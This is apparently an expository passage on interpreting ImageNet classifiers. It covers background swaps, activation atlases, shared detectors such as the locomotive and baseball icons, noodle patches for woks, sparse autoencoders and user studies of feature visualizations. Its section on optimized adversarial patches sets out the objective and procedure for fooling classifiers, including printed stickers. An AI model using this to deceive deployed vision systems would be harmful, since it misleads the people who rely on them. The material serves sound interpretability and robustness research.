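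Li (2026), in *A Hard Background Pairing Transfers across Classifiers and Images*, cut out eight kinds of vehicles and animals, pasted each onto eight kinds of background, including the two from the streetcar comparison, and tested 40 ImageNet classifiers of varied design. The table shows some results for half of the classifiers, given as the change in accuracy, in percentage points, from the same objects on plain grey.

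| Object | Sea | Building | Clouds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truck | −21.4 | −6.5 | −1.3 |
| Bus | −9.7 | −13.9 | −6.0 |
| Train | −3.8 | +1.3 | −1.8 |
| Airplane | −36.5 | −51.3 | −4.2 |

As the streetcar map suggests, a sea background hurts the recognition of trucks far more than buildings do. But recognition of buses suffers more in front of buildings, even though buses are mostly photographed in streets. One possible reason is that Li used crops in which a single material fills at least 90% of the picture, and a bare facade doesn't look much like a street. Rarity doesn't explain the airplane results either, since 37% of the airplane photographs in the collection Li used also contain a building. It is therefore risky to guess from common sense, or from a map, which background will hurt recognition.

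Li counted only the probabilities for the eight objects in the experiment. None of them was a boat, so these mistakes also weren't trucks classified as boats. The classifier got a truck at sea wrong if it gave a higher probability to another of the eight objects, such as a car, a train or a cat.

Li then used half of the classifiers to look for the most damaging way to assign each object its own background, and tested the result on the other 20 with new photographs. Li excluded six of these 20 because their accuracy changed too much when an object was pasted back into its own photograph. The remaining 14 averaged 50.3% accuracy with random assignments and 43.7% with the damaging one. All 14 lost accuracy, and most of the loss came from airplanes on buildings and trucks on the sea. Classifiers with higher ImageNet scores tended to lose less, which agrees with what Xiao and colleagues found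 six years earlier.

Models that learn from captioned pictures instead of a fixed list of classes have the same weakness. *The Margin Knows the Background* (2026) describes a test of such vision-language models on 23,176 composite pictures of birds. Moving birds from their usual type of background to the other lowered accuracy in all 12 comparisons. However, changing the background type shifted the model's preference for its original answer only 1.4 to 1.9 times as much as the control, which swapped in a different background of the same type, so a good part of the effect comes from changing the scene at all. The size of the effect also depends on the training method. The method in *LeVLJEPA* (2026) lost less accuracy on the background swaps of Xiao and colleagues than the methods it was compared with.

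These experiments also bear on whether backgrounds are fair context. If backgrounds helped models recognize objects that are easy to see, removing them should hurt recognition. But none of the 64 combinations Li tried beat plain grey by more than 1.3 points. Those backgrounds were not the objects' own, but *Response Wide Shut?* (2025) reports that vision-language models recognized objects considerably better when plain black or white replaced the background, probably because other objects in the scene had interfered.

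A swap test for fireboats and streetcars would paste cut-out streetcars into harbours and cut-out fireboats into streets, with a control for the effect of pasting. It could show whether water leads the classifier to choose "fireboat" even when a streetcar is in plain view. It couldn't isolate the effect of the windows, because they move with the object. To test such a part separately, a researcher has to paste it into a photograph of something else, as Carter and colleagues did with other pairs of classes.

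## Scuba diver and great white shark: detectors shared between unlike objects

Carter and colleagues chose which objects to paste into photographs by using class activation atlases, maps that contain only what supports one chosen class. To make each atlas, they discarded the irrelevant vectors, arranged the rest from scratch and drew new icons, whereas the "fireboat" map kept the irrelevant icons in place and made them transparent. They preferred t-SNE to UMAP for the new arrangement, probably because so few vectors remained.

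Carter's blog post shows atlases for several classes. The "red fox" atlas has pointed ears and white snouts surrounded by red fur, along with woods and snow. The "ibex" atlas has horns and brown fur, but also rocky hillsides. The "artichoke" atlas has purple flowers next to the vegetable's green scales, presumably because some training photographs show the plant in bloom. The atlases don't distinguish parts of the object, such as an ibex's horns, from its surroundings, such as hillsides, so the viewer has to make that judgement.

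### Choosing which vectors to keep

One way to build the atlas of a class is to keep only the vectors that support that class more than any other. Each vector has one strongest class, so a sample of a million leaves about 1,000 vectors per class on average. For "snorkel", the resulting atlas shows the ocean, underwater scenes and colourful masks. This filter also keeps weak responses, such as those to plain backgrounds, if they don't support another class more. But it can miss the fish that often swim near snorkellers, because a fish may raise the "snorkel" logit a lot and still raise another class's logit more.

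The alternative is to keep every vector with a large enough attribution to the class, regardless of which other classes it supports. This adds the fish and removes the faint backgrounds. The table shows this with invented numbers and an attribution threshold of 1.

| What is at the position | Attribution to "snorkel" | Highest attribution to another class | Kept by strongest class | Kept by size |
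|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diving mask | 2.5 | 0.9 | yes | yes |
| Open water | 0.05 | 0.03 | yes | no |
| Fish | 1.5 | 3.0 | no | yes |

The filter by size can hide a cue that has a small effect at each position but a large effect in total. In mixed4d, which has 196 positions per photograph, open water at 150 positions would add 7.5 to the "snorkel" logit, while a fish covering four positions would add 6.

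The filter by strongest class has a more serious gap for anyone looking for faults, because it removes any cue that counts more towards another class, and that includes most detectors borrowed from other classes. It would have removed both of the odd icons that Carter and colleagues later found, because one mainly supports "steam locomotive" and the other "baseball". The researchers used the filter by size for their comparisons between classes.

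"Activation Atlas" compares two similar classes by putting both into one plot. An icon's horizontal position is the difference between its attributions to the two classes, and t-SNE places similar icons at similar heights. With "snorkel" on the left and "scuba diver" on the right, an icon at the far right supports "scuba diver" much more than "snorkel".

The difference is a sensible thing to plot because it determines the odds between the two classes. A vector that adds 5 to both logits lands in the middle of the plot. It leaves these odds unchanged, although it makes both classes more likely relative to the other 998. (In layers before mixed5b, the attributions and therefore the positions are approximate.)

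### A locomotive under water

The snorkel side of the plot shows clear tubes, presumably snorkels, and bird-like creatures. The scuba side shows shark-like creatures and something round, shiny and metallic. The birds and sharks probably reflect where people take such photographs, since snorkellers stay at the surface and divers go deeper. The metallic icon is stranger because it strongly supports "steam locomotive".

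A diver's air tank is a metal cylinder with a rounded end, a bit like the front of a locomotive's boiler. Carter and colleagues concluded that the network seemed to use its locomotive detectors to identify air tanks. To test this, they pasted a picture of a steam locomotive into an ImageNet photograph labelled "snorkel", and the network's top label changed to "scuba diver".

"Activation Atlas" uses the term "multi-use" feature for a detector that reacts to very different things that look similar. "Shared detector" is a more descriptive name.

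Relying on an air tank is reasonable, since it is one of the clearest differences between a diver and a snorkeller. But the detector is too coarse to distinguish a tank from a locomotive's boiler. Training does little to refine it, because the rest of the photograph, such as rails or water, is nearly always enough to tell a locomotive from a diver. Ordinary test photographs won't expose the fault either, because they don't show locomotives under water.

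OpenAI's *Introducing activation atlases* distinguishes this kind of fault from a spurious correlation. The two need different repairs. If a network associates cows with grass, a developer can collect more photographs of cows on beaches. But the photographs of divers contain no locomotives to remove, so the developer would have to add pictures of locomotives in places where they never occur, or make the network learn a finer detector in some other way.

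### A baseball next to a whale

In the second comparison, between "grey whale" and "great white shark", one of the shark icons looked like a baseball. The same detector appeared in the "great white shark" atlas for mixed5b. According to Carter's blog post, the rest of that atlas contains expected features such as water and triangular fins. The baseball-like icon's attributions were to many kinds of balls, with "baseball" at the top. Carter and colleagues explain this by a resemblance between the red stitching on a white ball and the white teeth and pink inside of a shark's mouth.

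"Activation Atlas" describes a test in which a baseball was pasted into a photograph of a grey whale. A small ball changed the top label to "great white shark", and enlarging the ball changed it to "baseball".

This order makes sense given how the logits add up. Suppose the ball covers some of the 49 positions in mixed5b, and each covered position lowers the "grey whale" logit by 0.2, because it hides part of the scene, while raising "great white shark" by 0.3 and "baseball" by 1. The sizes of these changes and the starting values are invented.

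| Positions covered | "Grey whale" | "Great white shark" | "Baseball" | Top label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 10.5 | 1.0 | grey whale |
| 1 | 11.8 | 10.8 | 2.0 | grey whale |
| 4 | 11.2 | 11.7 | 5.0 | great white shark |
| 9 | 10.2 | 13.2 | 10.0 | great white shark |
| 16 | 8.8 | 15.3 | 17.0 | baseball |

The ball is much better evidence for a baseball than for a shark. But before the ball is added, "great white shark" scores just below "grey whale", as one would expect for two large sea animals, while "baseball" scores far below both. A small patch therefore works best between classes that already have similar scores. The same ball would be very unlikely to make the classifier label a photograph of a kitchen as a shark.

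### Does the new label prove that the detector is shared?

The change of label is weaker evidence for a shared detector than it seems, because it could happen without one. Suppose the example has no shared detector, so the "great white shark" logit stays at 10.5 whatever the size of the ball. When the ball covers nine positions, the logits are 10.2 for the whale, 10.5 for the shark and 10.0 for the baseball. When it covers 16, "baseball" has the highest logit. The labels still go from whale to shark to baseball, but only because the ball hides evidence for the whale.

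To check whether hiding part of the photograph was enough to change the label, Carter and colleagues compared their patches with patches of random noise, which hide just as much but contain no ball. OpenAI also reported that some attacks on shared detectors worked up to 93% of the time, and covering part of a picture seems unlikely to produce one particular wrong label that often.

The atlas for mixed5b provides more direct evidence. Attribution is exact in that layer, so the vectors behind an icon with a large attribution to "great white shark" raise that class's logit on average. One such icon looks like a baseball, so it is fair to conclude that responses typical of baseballs count towards "great white shark". The patch test confirms that this can affect the classification of a whole photograph.

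The explanation involving teeth and gums is less certain because it depends on how a person interprets an icon. The sample of a million photographs should include about 1,000 of baseballs, and their vectors could produce a baseball icon in the shark atlas without any contribution from sharks' mouths. Averaging could also cause an error, because one grid cell can contain vectors from both balls and mouths, and its icon would then blend two things that the network represents separately.

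The ball's stitching may not matter, either. The detector also supports the labels for various other balls, most of which have no red stitching. Perhaps it responds to a pale, round shape, or to a bright object with a sharp outline. If so, a plain white ball should change the network's label from whale to shark about as well as a baseball does. If the stitching matters, a plain ball should fail, and a flat piece of white leather with a red seam should work. The most direct check would be to run close-ups of sharks' mouths through the network and measure the same detector. Carter and colleagues report none of these tests.

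A year later, Carter, Schubert and Olah, three of the five researchers behind the atlas article, were working at OpenAI on much stricter standards for such claims. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) sets out seven kinds of evidence for what a detector detects, using neurons for curved lines as its example. The researchers synthesized images that excite such a neuron, collected photographs that excite it strongly or moderately, drew artificial curves, and rotated the photographs to see when the neuron stopped responding. They also traced its inputs from earlier layers and its uses in later ones, and rebuilt the detector by setting the weights by hand. They considered synthesized images and photographs together to be quite a strong case. For the baseball detector, Carter and colleagues present the synthesized image and the effect on the label, but no collection of photographs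 that excite it.

### Similar looks or shared neurons

Earlier work had found signs that neurons in InceptionV1 respond to different things that look alike. Koop's lecture slides *eXplainable Artificial Intelligence* (2021) reproduce several examples from *Feature Visualization* and *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*. The photographs that activate one neuron in mixed4a suggest that it detects baseballs, but its synthesized image suggests stripes. Another neuron responds to both dog fur and a spoon of similar colour and texture.

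In a photograph of a Labrador, the lower part of the snout supported "tennis ball" and "granny smith apple" at layer mixed4d. This case may combine both kinds of fault. Dogs often carry tennis balls, so the network could have learned that association from the training photographs. The snout may also have supported "granny smith apple" because the apple looks like a tennis ball.

But objects can also share a neuron without looking alike. For example, one neuron in mixed4e responds to both cats and cars. Olah and colleagues rule out a subtle resemblance because the synthesized images show whiskers and eyes, furry legs, and shiny car fronts as separate things. They call such a neuron polysemantic, meaning it responds to several unrelated inputs.

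Olah and colleagues also traced how the network mixes cars with animals. In mixed4c, one neuron detects cars by their windows at the top and wheels at the bottom. The next layer has no dedicated car neuron, and the network spreads the information about cars over several neurons that mainly detect dogs. Olah and colleagues call this superposition and think it saves neurons for more important tasks. A layer with 512 neurons has room for only 512 directions at right angles to one another, but for vastly more that are nearly at right angles. If each feature has its own direction, the layer can represent many more features than it has neurons, with some interference between them.

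According to Olah and colleagues, later layers can still recover the dog information accurately as long as cars and dogs do not occur together. Pasting a baseball into a picture of the sea breaks this kind of condition. Suppose the network detects no resemblance between baseballs and sharks but happens to represent them with some of the same neurons. A ball would then slightly raise the shark logit wherever it appeared. On a baseball field this would not change the label, because the "baseball" logit would be much higher. Next to a whale, it could be enough to change the label. Superposition could therefore produce the same icon and the same change of label as a resemblance between stitching and teeth.

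Training a second network on the same photographs would help distinguish the two explanations. The network should make similar mistakes if the cause is a resemblance, but confuse different pairs of objects if the sharing of neurons is largely arbitrary.

In *Diagnostics for Deep Neural Networks with Automated Copy/Paste Attacks*, Casper, Hariharan and Hadfield-Menell (2022) used an automated search to find natural pictures that would fool ResNet-18, another convolutional network trained on ImageNet. The search found successful patches for all nine earlier attacks they knew of, including the three from the atlas article. In most of the nine cases, the patches had features similar to those the original researchers had identified. This is some evidence that resemblance is the usual cause, though the baseball could be an exception.

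Casper and colleagues also found new confusions that seem to come from resemblance, such as between black-and-white birds and killer whales, or red or orange cars and fiddler crabs. They attribute these to the way the network represents images, and treat them separately from faults caused by biased training photographs. OpenAI draws a similar distinction, but both groups infer the cause from what the pictures have in common.

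### Taking shared detectors apart

More recent work on InceptionV1 tries to separate a neuron's meanings with sparse autoencoders, additional networks that rewrite each activation vector as a sum of a few recurring patterns. Gorton (2024) applied them to five early layers in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*. One neuron in mixed3b responds to curves in two very different orientations. The autoencoder split it mainly into three patterns, one for each orientation and one that still responded to both.

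Gorton suspected the double pattern was a failure of the method, and trained two more autoencoders with a stronger penalty on using many patterns at once. The double pattern weakened and the two single ones strengthened. Another neuron, which responds to the edges of objects and responds more strongly when one side is fur, separated into a general edge detector and one specifically for fur.

The same method could help explain the baseball icon. If baseballs and sharks' mouths still excited a single pattern after the split, that would point to a resemblance, while two separate patterns that share some neurons would point to superposition. However, the double curve suggests that the answer can depend on how strongly the researcher sets the penalty.

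In *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders*, Bozoukov (2025) extended the work to layers mixed4a to mixed4e, training each autoencoder on about a billion activation vectors. The patterns include animals facing left or right, parts of animals, particular dog breeds and colours. Bozoukov also cites separate work by Gorton that extracted interpretable patterns from polysemantic neurons in mixed5b, the layer where the baseball icon appears in the shark atlas.

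Neither paper examines the baseball or locomotive detector. Both researchers favoured positions with strong responses when they sampled the training photographs, to save computing time. This should work well for finding baseballs and air tanks, but less well for finding misleading backgrounds, which mostly produce weak responses. The atlas instead samples positions at random.

A simpler check is to collect the parts of photographs that activate a detector most strongly and sort them by content. *Disentangling Polysemantic Neurons with a Null-Calibrated Polysemanticity Index and Causal Patch Interventions* (2025) describes a way to do this for single neurons. It crops each photograph to the relevant part and uses CLIP, a model trained on captioned pictures, to turn each crop into a list of 512 numbers that reflects its content. *DUNE* (2026) also starts from the strongest responses, on the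 assumption that a polysemantic neuron's different meanings will appear among them.

The number of crops collected would matter for the shark, because if baseballs excite the detector more than sharks' mouths do, the top hundred crops could all be baseballs even though the detector responds to both. The method in *DUNE* can include weaker responses by collecting more crops. Gorton instead divided the range from zero to the strongest response into ten equal intervals and sampled photographs from each. If sharks' mouths appeared in the middle intervals, that would support Carter and colleagues' explanation. If they appeared in none, probably only the person looking at the icon sees a resemblance to stitching.

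## Frying pan and wok: noodles, and how often the patches worked

The third comparison in *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* is between "frying pan" and "wok". Many of the differences between their icons are unsurprising. OpenAI describes the frying pans as more squarish and the woks as rounder and deeper. But the wok side of the plot also has icons that look like noodles, and these strongly support the ImageNet class "carbonara", a pasta dish.

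Carter told VentureBeat that the researchers had not known about this cue until they saw it in the atlas. To test it, they pasted a picture of noodles into a photograph labelled "frying pan". The noodles lowered the score for "frying pan", but by less than the locomotive and the baseball had lowered the scores for the original classes in their photographs.

### Noodles as evidence for a wok

Carter and colleagues say the effect was weaker because the noodle icons were closer to the middle of the plot, where icons support both classes about equally.

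Suppose the "frying pan" logit is 1.5 higher than the "wok" logit, and each position that a patch covers in mixed5b adds 0.3 to "wok". If the patch adds nothing to "frying pan", "wok" becomes the top label once the patch covers more than 5 of the 49 positions. If the patch also adds 0.2 to "frying pan" at each position, it has to cover more than 15, nearly a third of the picture. A patch that large might well change the label to "carbonara", just as the largest ball changed the whale's label to "baseball".

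The cause also seems to differ from that of the other two confusions, because noodles look nothing like a wok. Carter and colleagues suspect that the training set contained more pictures of woks with noodles than of frying pans with noodles. If so, the confusion comes from a spurious correlation rather than a shared detector. This is plausible, but they don't report how many pictures in either class contain noodles.

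Counting the training photographs that contain noodles would not take long, because two ImageNet classes of average size have about 2,600 photographs between them. The count would help show whether the network gives noodles more weight than the photographs justify.

Suppose noodles appear in 12% of the wok photographs and 3% of the frying-pan photographs. If the rest of the picture has no bearing on whether there are noodles in it, seeing noodles should multiply the odds of "wok" against "frying pan" by four. A photograph with odds of 20 to 1 in favour of "frying pan" would drop to 5 to 1 and keep its label. Only photographs with odds below 4 to 1 would change. So if noodles changed nearly half of all frying-pan photographs, either the network was already unsure about nearly half of them, or it was giving noodles too much weight. (The patch could also have hidden part of the pan.)

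The closest measured parallel is in *Salient ImageNet*, which reports that ResNet-50 relies on food to recognize the class "plate", and that a small amount of random noise over the food lowered accuracy by 32.31%. That experiment obscures a cue where it normally occurs, while the noodle patch adds one where it is less common. The results can differ, because a network might need food to recognize a half-hidden plate yet never label a bowl of soup as a plate. The noodle patch is more direct evidence of a fault, because it can change the label while the frying pan is still in view.

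OpenAI found the noodles particularly interesting even though other patches worked more often. Noodles often appear with woks but do not make a pan a wok, and OpenAI saw the same structure in problems of fairness and bias. Olah drew the same comparison when he spoke to VentureBeat, describing bias as a case where a model learns something that happens to be correlated with the answer in the training set. A face classifier that used skin colour to guess someone's job would be an example. Relying on that cue would do far more harm than mistaking a frying pan for a wok, but a researcher could look for it in the same way.

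### Ten patches and 1,000 photographs

One altered photograph shows only that a mistake is possible, so Schubert tested the patches on a larger scale. For each pair of classes, the researchers used ten patches, including the one from the original example, and applied each to 1,000 ImageNet training photographs of the class they wanted to disguise. Across three pairs, this made 30 patches and 30,000 patched photographs, not counting variations in the patches' position or size.

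Carter and colleagues and OpenAI published these success rates, where success means that the network gave the intended wrong label:

| Patches | Position and size | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| All patches together | not specified | about 2 in 5 |
| All patches together | best of the four corners, most effective size | about 1 in 2 |
| Noodles, from "frying pan" to "wok" | "the corner", size not specified | 45% |
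| The most successful patches for shared detectors | not specified | up to 93% |

VentureBeat says the 1,000 photographs came from the target class, but this must be a mistake. Photographs of woks already have the label "wok", so there would be nothing to change.

OpenAI does not say whether 45% is the rate for a fixed corner or for the best of the four, or whether it comes from one picture of noodles or is the average of ten. Both details affect how the noodles compare with the other patches. Carter and colleagues describe the noodles as the less effective example, yet 45% is above the overall rate of about 40%. If 45% is the rate for the best position, the noodles did slightly worse than the average of about 50%, which fits that description. If it is the rate for an ordinary position, many of the other patches must have done badly, even though some reached 93%.

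Choosing the best corner helps surprisingly little. If a patch had a 40% chance of working in each corner, and the four chances were independent, at least one corner would work in 87% of the photographs. The reported rate is only about 50%, even when the best patch size is chosen too. Assuming the researchers chose the corner separately for each photograph, this means that a patch that fails in one corner of a photograph usually fails in the others. Success would then depend mostly on how close the two classes were before the patch was added, or on which patch was used.

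Size has a less predictable effect. Enlarging the baseball made that attack fail, but according to VentureBeat, "scuba diver" was still among the five highest-ranked labels when the locomotive was nearly half the size of the picture. Probably no single size is best for all patches.

### How far the test can be trusted

The uncertainty comes from the choice of classes, patches and controls rather than the number of photographs. With 1,000 photographs, random variation in which ones were chosen would typically shift a rate of 45% by no more than about 3 percentage points either way.

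Carter and colleagues also tested patches of random noise, a sensible control for the effect of hiding part of the image. The labelled object in an ImageNet photograph is usually near the middle, so a patch in a corner should mostly hide background, though some pans will extend into the corners.

However, noise has no objects, outlines or food, so it differs from a picture of noodles in almost every way except size. A picture of peas might work as well as noodles, in which case the network would be associating woks with food in general. The pasted picture might also show the rim of a round dish, which would itself resemble a wok. Better controls would include noodles cropped to exclude any dish, other foods, and arbitrary objects such as a shoe. A fried egg would be especially useful, since it ought to favour "frying pan" if the effect comes from which foods appear with which pans in the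 training photographs.

Casper and colleagues later tested their automated search for such patches on ResNet-18. They paired each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes with the five classes the network most often confused it with, and pasted ten natural pictures for each pair at random positions. Of these 50,000 pictures, 6.9% produced the intended wrong label at least half the time, compared with 10.4% of the controls, which were pieces cut from the middle of photographs of the target class. So even a piece of a real wok would often fail to change the label from frying pan to wok. By comparison, 45% for noodles is a strong result, although the network and the placement were different.

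Casper and colleagues also subtracted the share of photographs that the network gave the target label without a patch. This matters for similar classes, because a network will sometimes mistake a frying pan for a wok even without a patch. Carter and colleagues write that their patches "flip" the label, which suggests that they counted only photographs whose label changed, but they do not explain the calculation.

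Using training photographs is a smaller weakness. ImageNet's validation set has only 50 photographs per class, so the researchers had to use training photographs to test 1,000. Training had already adjusted the network's weights to label those photographs correctly, so the network is probably more confident about them than about new ones. If so, the patches would work on new photographs more often than the published rates indicate.

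The choice of class pairs is a more serious problem. Carter and colleagues acknowledge that not all comparisons between classes reveal such patches, that some icons have no effect, and that they tested only one model. The 1,000 classes form 499,500 possible pairs, and they report results for three in which they had already found something. The rate of two in five therefore describes the patches they selected, not how often a person who reads an atlas and pastes in whatever looks odd will succeed.

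A later comparison suggests that some pairs of classes are much harder. In *Robust Feature-Level Adversaries are Interpretability Tools*, Casper, Nadeau and colleagues (2021) applied a method inspired by the atlas article to Indian and African elephants. They found no sign that feature visualization could suggest a useful object to paste. The two elephants share many features, so pictures of what supports one class mostly show what supports the other too. Frying pans and woks are also similar, but noodles happened to stand out as a difference between them.

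Carter and colleagues think a different approach would most likely work better for finding such patches systematically. They credit the atlas with revealing, before anyone knew to look for them, that the patches existed.

### Optimized adversarial patches

*Adversarial Patch* (Brown, Mané and colleagues, 2017) showed how to compute a patch that makes a classifier give a chosen label in almost any scene. Carter and colleagues call such patches far more effective than their own, so someone who only wanted to fool a classifier could use a computed patch instead of noodles.

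The method is similar to feature visualization, except that the picture has to work when it covers only part of a photograph. An algorithm pastes the current version of the patch into a photograph at a random position, size and angle. It measures the probability of the target class, adjusts the pixels of the patch to raise that probability, and repeats the process with other photographs and placements. In symbols, it looks for the patch

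p̂ = arg max_p E[log Pr(ŷ | A(p, x, l, t))],

where A(p, x, l, t) is the photograph x with the patch p pasted at location l after a transformation t, such as a rotation. The target class is ŷ, and E is the average over random photographs, locations and transformations. Because the average covers many different scenes, the patch cannot depend on what happens to be in any one of them.

Brown and colleagues chose "toaster" as the target. They trained one patch on five ImageNet networks together and others on a single network. For a harder test, they trained a patch on four networks and tried it on a fifth that they had not used in training. They tested each size of patch on 400 photographs, placing it at random positions. As a control, they pasted in a photograph of a real toaster, which did poorly compared with the computed patches.

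The patch also worked as a printed sticker. One network labelled a photograph of a table with a banana and a notebook as "banana" with 97% confidence. When the researchers put the sticker on the table and took another photograph, the network labelled it "toaster" with 99% confidence. The patch worked only some of the time in an image-recognition app it was not designed to fool, and only when it filled a large part of the picture.

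*Adversarial Patch* offers an explanation for this power. Each training photograph has only one correct label, so a network has to learn which item is most salient. The algorithm can then produce a patch that is more salient to the network than any real object.

The noodles change the label from one kind of pan to another that was already close, so salience alone does not explain their effect. If it did, the new label should be "carbonara", the class the patch's icons support most. The same goes for the small baseball.

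In a 2021 comparison of methods, Casper and colleagues pasted natural pictures of randomly chosen target classes into photographs and measured ResNet-50's average confidence in the target. It was 0.0024 for whole pictures and 0.0018 for pieces from the middle. Spreading the probability evenly over 1,000 classes would give each class 0.001, so even a real picture of the target has almost no effect in an unrelated scene.

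Optimized patches have become a standard test of how easily a network can be fooled. *ImageNet-Patch* (2022) provides a set of these patches, made with the ensemble method of Brown and colleagues, for measuring how much they reduce different networks' accuracy. It compares them with random patches, much as Carter and colleagues compared theirs with noise.

### A patch as a test of understanding

People can compute an optimized patch without knowing why it works. The algorithm needs the network's gradients and a target label, and its success shows that the network has a weakness but doesn't identify the cause. But to paste noodles next to a frying pan, a person first has to form a hypothesis about what the network associates with woks, and the result can prove that hypothesis wrong.

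Carter's blog post presents the baseball patch as a test of a shortcut suggested by the atlas. Olah took a similar view in the WIRED article *Shark or Baseball?* (2019), conceding that saboteurs have easier and subtler methods. Olah was excited that people could learn enough about a network to fool it by hand, but also warned that in interpretability work "maybe you're fooling yourself". A person can see noodles in an icon even if noodles don't matter to the network, but whether a photograph of noodles changes the label doesn't depend on what that person believes.

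Using a natural picture instead of an optimized one also makes it easier to tell why a patch works. Casper and colleagues pointed out in 2021 that even an optimized patch that looks like something familiar might work either because of what a person recognizes in it or because of "hidden motifs", patterns that the algorithm added and the person overlooks. They therefore tested their interpretations by pasting in natural objects. An ordinary photograph of noodles is unlikely to contain a hidden pattern that happens to produce "wok", because nobody has tuned its pixels to the network.

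*Adversarial Doodles* (2023) falls between the two approaches. An algorithm designs simple shapes that must still fool a classifier when a person draws them by hand. Redrawing loses the exact pixels, so the rough shape has to be enough to fool the network. But the algorithm chooses the shape and a person has to work out afterwards why it works, whereas with the noodles the person's explanation came first.

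A natural patch can fool a classifier without revealing which of the patch's features caused the error. In one of the automated searches by Casper and colleagues, the pictures that made a classifier mistake one dog breed for another included brown animals, eyes, noses, blue backgrounds and green grass. Each of these features appeared in several pictures, and inspection alone could not show which of them mattered. The noodle picture could work because of the noodles' colour, their strands or the dish they are in. Testing a picture of rice in the same dish would help to rule out the dish, and testing one of tangled yellow yarn would show whether colour and texture are enough.

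Trial and error can also weaken the test. A researcher who tries 200 pictures and reports the ten that work has done by hand some of what an optimizer does with gradients. The pictures are still natural, but they may share a property the researcher never considered. In 2021, Casper and colleagues limited this kind of selection by trying at most ten natural pictures for each attack, with one exception.

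In a stricter version of the noodle experiment, a researcher would go through the "frying pan" and "wok" plot before any testing and write down, for each icon, whether the matching object should change the label and in which direction. The list would include objects from the middle of the plot, which should have little effect. Someone else would choose the pictures and test them all. The share of correct predictions would measure how well a person can understand the network from its atlas.

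## Whether the layout and the icons can mislead

An atlas can mislead if the map merges or misplaces groups of vectors, or if an icon gives the wrong idea of what a group responds to. Carter and colleagues list most of the map's weaknesses in *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*. Most of the evidence about icons is newer and comes from experiments with volunteers and studies in which researchers faked such pictures.

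### Settings, grid lines and paths

UMAP's output can change a lot with its settings, as Carter and colleagues warn. One setting is the number of neighbours linked to each vector, which is 20 in the released notebook. Lower values make the layout follow finer detail, while higher values favour the overall shape. The settings affect which vectors share a cell, and therefore which icons exist. They cannot create a false attribution, because the code calculates attributions from the original vectors. An icon is more credible if it appears in more than one arrangement, as the baseball does in the comparison of whales and sharks and in the separate atlas for "great white shark".

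The size of the grid cells affects what an atlas shows, much as the width of the bars affects a histogram, and a rare cue can disappear if the cells are too large or too small. Suppose a cell contains 250 vectors that all respond to food with a strength of 4, and five of them also respond to noodles with a strength of 10. The average noodle response is only 0.2, so the icon will show food without noodles. Smaller cells could separate the five vectors from the rest. But with 100,000 vectors, a grid of 100 by 100 cells would have only ten vectors per cell on average, and the notebook leaves a cell blank if it has ten or fewer vectors.

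Biologists have argued more fiercely over the same algorithms, which they use to map cells by the activity of their genes. In *The specious art of single-cell genomics* (2023), Tara Chari and Lior Pachter argued that reducing hundreds or thousands of dimensions to two distorts the data so badly that such maps are counterproductive for exploration. They forced cell data into the outline of an elephant, and the resulting map did about as well on their measures as the usual ones. Jan Lause, Philipp Berens and Dmitry Kobak replied in 2024 that these were the wrong measures. They agreed that t-SNE and UMAP do not preserve distances, but found that the usual maps did much better than the elephant at keeping neighbours together and cells of the same type together.

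An atlas depends mainly on the layout placing similar activation vectors near each other. A cell's average is meaningful if the vectors in it are similar, wherever the cell is on the map.

Paths across the map are less certain, because each step joins neighbours but the whole path covers a long distance. Gilboa and Gur-Ari created a test case with a known answer. They shifted images of handwritten digits sideways in all 28 possible ways, with whatever left the picture on one side coming back in on the other, so that each digit returned to its starting position after 28 steps. In the map of a network with 2,048 neurons in the relevant layer, the vectors for each digit formed a ring, and the position on the ring matched the size of the shift. UMAP had no information about the shifts, so the ring must reflect something in the network's responses.

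A smooth path on a map can therefore be real, but no one has checked the paths in the mixed4c atlas in this way. A researcher could check the path through the plants by measuring whether the original photographs get blurrier from cell to cell.

### Combinations that no map shows

A bigger sample would fill some of the gaps in an atlas, but it would not show how features combine. Carter and colleagues concede that by sampling only the mixtures of neurons that occur in practice, atlases "completely lose the original compositional structure". An atlas therefore does not show how the network responds when the features in two of its icons appear in the same picture. It also cannot show every connection between its regions, because each cell on a flat map has only a few neighbours, while water, for example, may be related to boats, fish, beaches and swimmers.

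The pasted patches create combinations that the photographs lack. For example, no cell of the atlas represents a locomotive under water. The researchers saw the locomotive and the water in separate icons and had to imagine them together. Combining them this way is fairly safe at mixed5b, because the contributions to a logit add up. In earlier layers, the effect of one feature can depend on another, so a fault that arises only when two cues occur together may not show in the attribution of either.

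Carter and colleagues vaguely suspected that matrix factorization, which breaks vectors down into a few recurring components, could recover part of the lost structure. The sparse autoencoders that Gorton and Bozoukov later applied to InceptionV1 break vectors down in a similar way.

### Testing the pictures on people

An icon is useful if it helps a person predict what the network will respond to. *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) tested this for single detectors in InceptionV1. Participants looked at reference images that excited a detector strongly and others that excited it as little as possible, then had to choose which of two new photographs excited it more. The reference images were either ordinary photographs or synthetic images made with the method in *Feature Visualization*.

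The ten participants in the main experiment chose correctly 82% of the time with synthetic images and 92% with photographs. They were also faster and more confident with photographs. Without reference images, they were close to the 50% expected from guessing. In a second experiment with 23 people, experts did no better than laypeople. Choosing detectors that looked easy to interpret made no significant difference either, so an unlucky choice of detectors doesn't explain the result.

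An atlas cell has only one icon and no counterexamples. When Borowski and colleagues gave participants a single strongly exciting image, accuracy fell to 65% for synthetic images and 73% for photographs. The 65% is the closest available figure for an atlas, and it is low for a choice between two very different photographs. It may underestimate how well people interpret an atlas, because the neighbouring icons provide some context and each icon stands for a combination of detectors, which Carter and colleagues expected to be easier to interpret than a single detector.

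People usually defend synthetic images by saying that they separate what causes a response from what merely accompanies it. If so, they should be especially helpful for predicting how a detector's response changes when part of a photograph is covered. In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) tested this with two versions of a photograph, each with a square covering a different part. One square was placed to reduce the detector's response as much as possible and the other to reduce it as little as possible. Participants had to pick the version that excited the detector more.

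| Task | No reference images | Synthetic images | Photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose between two photographs, several references | about 50% | 82% | 92% |
| Choose between two photographs, one reference | not tested | 65% | 73% |
| Choose between two covered versions | 60% | 67–68% | 66–67% |

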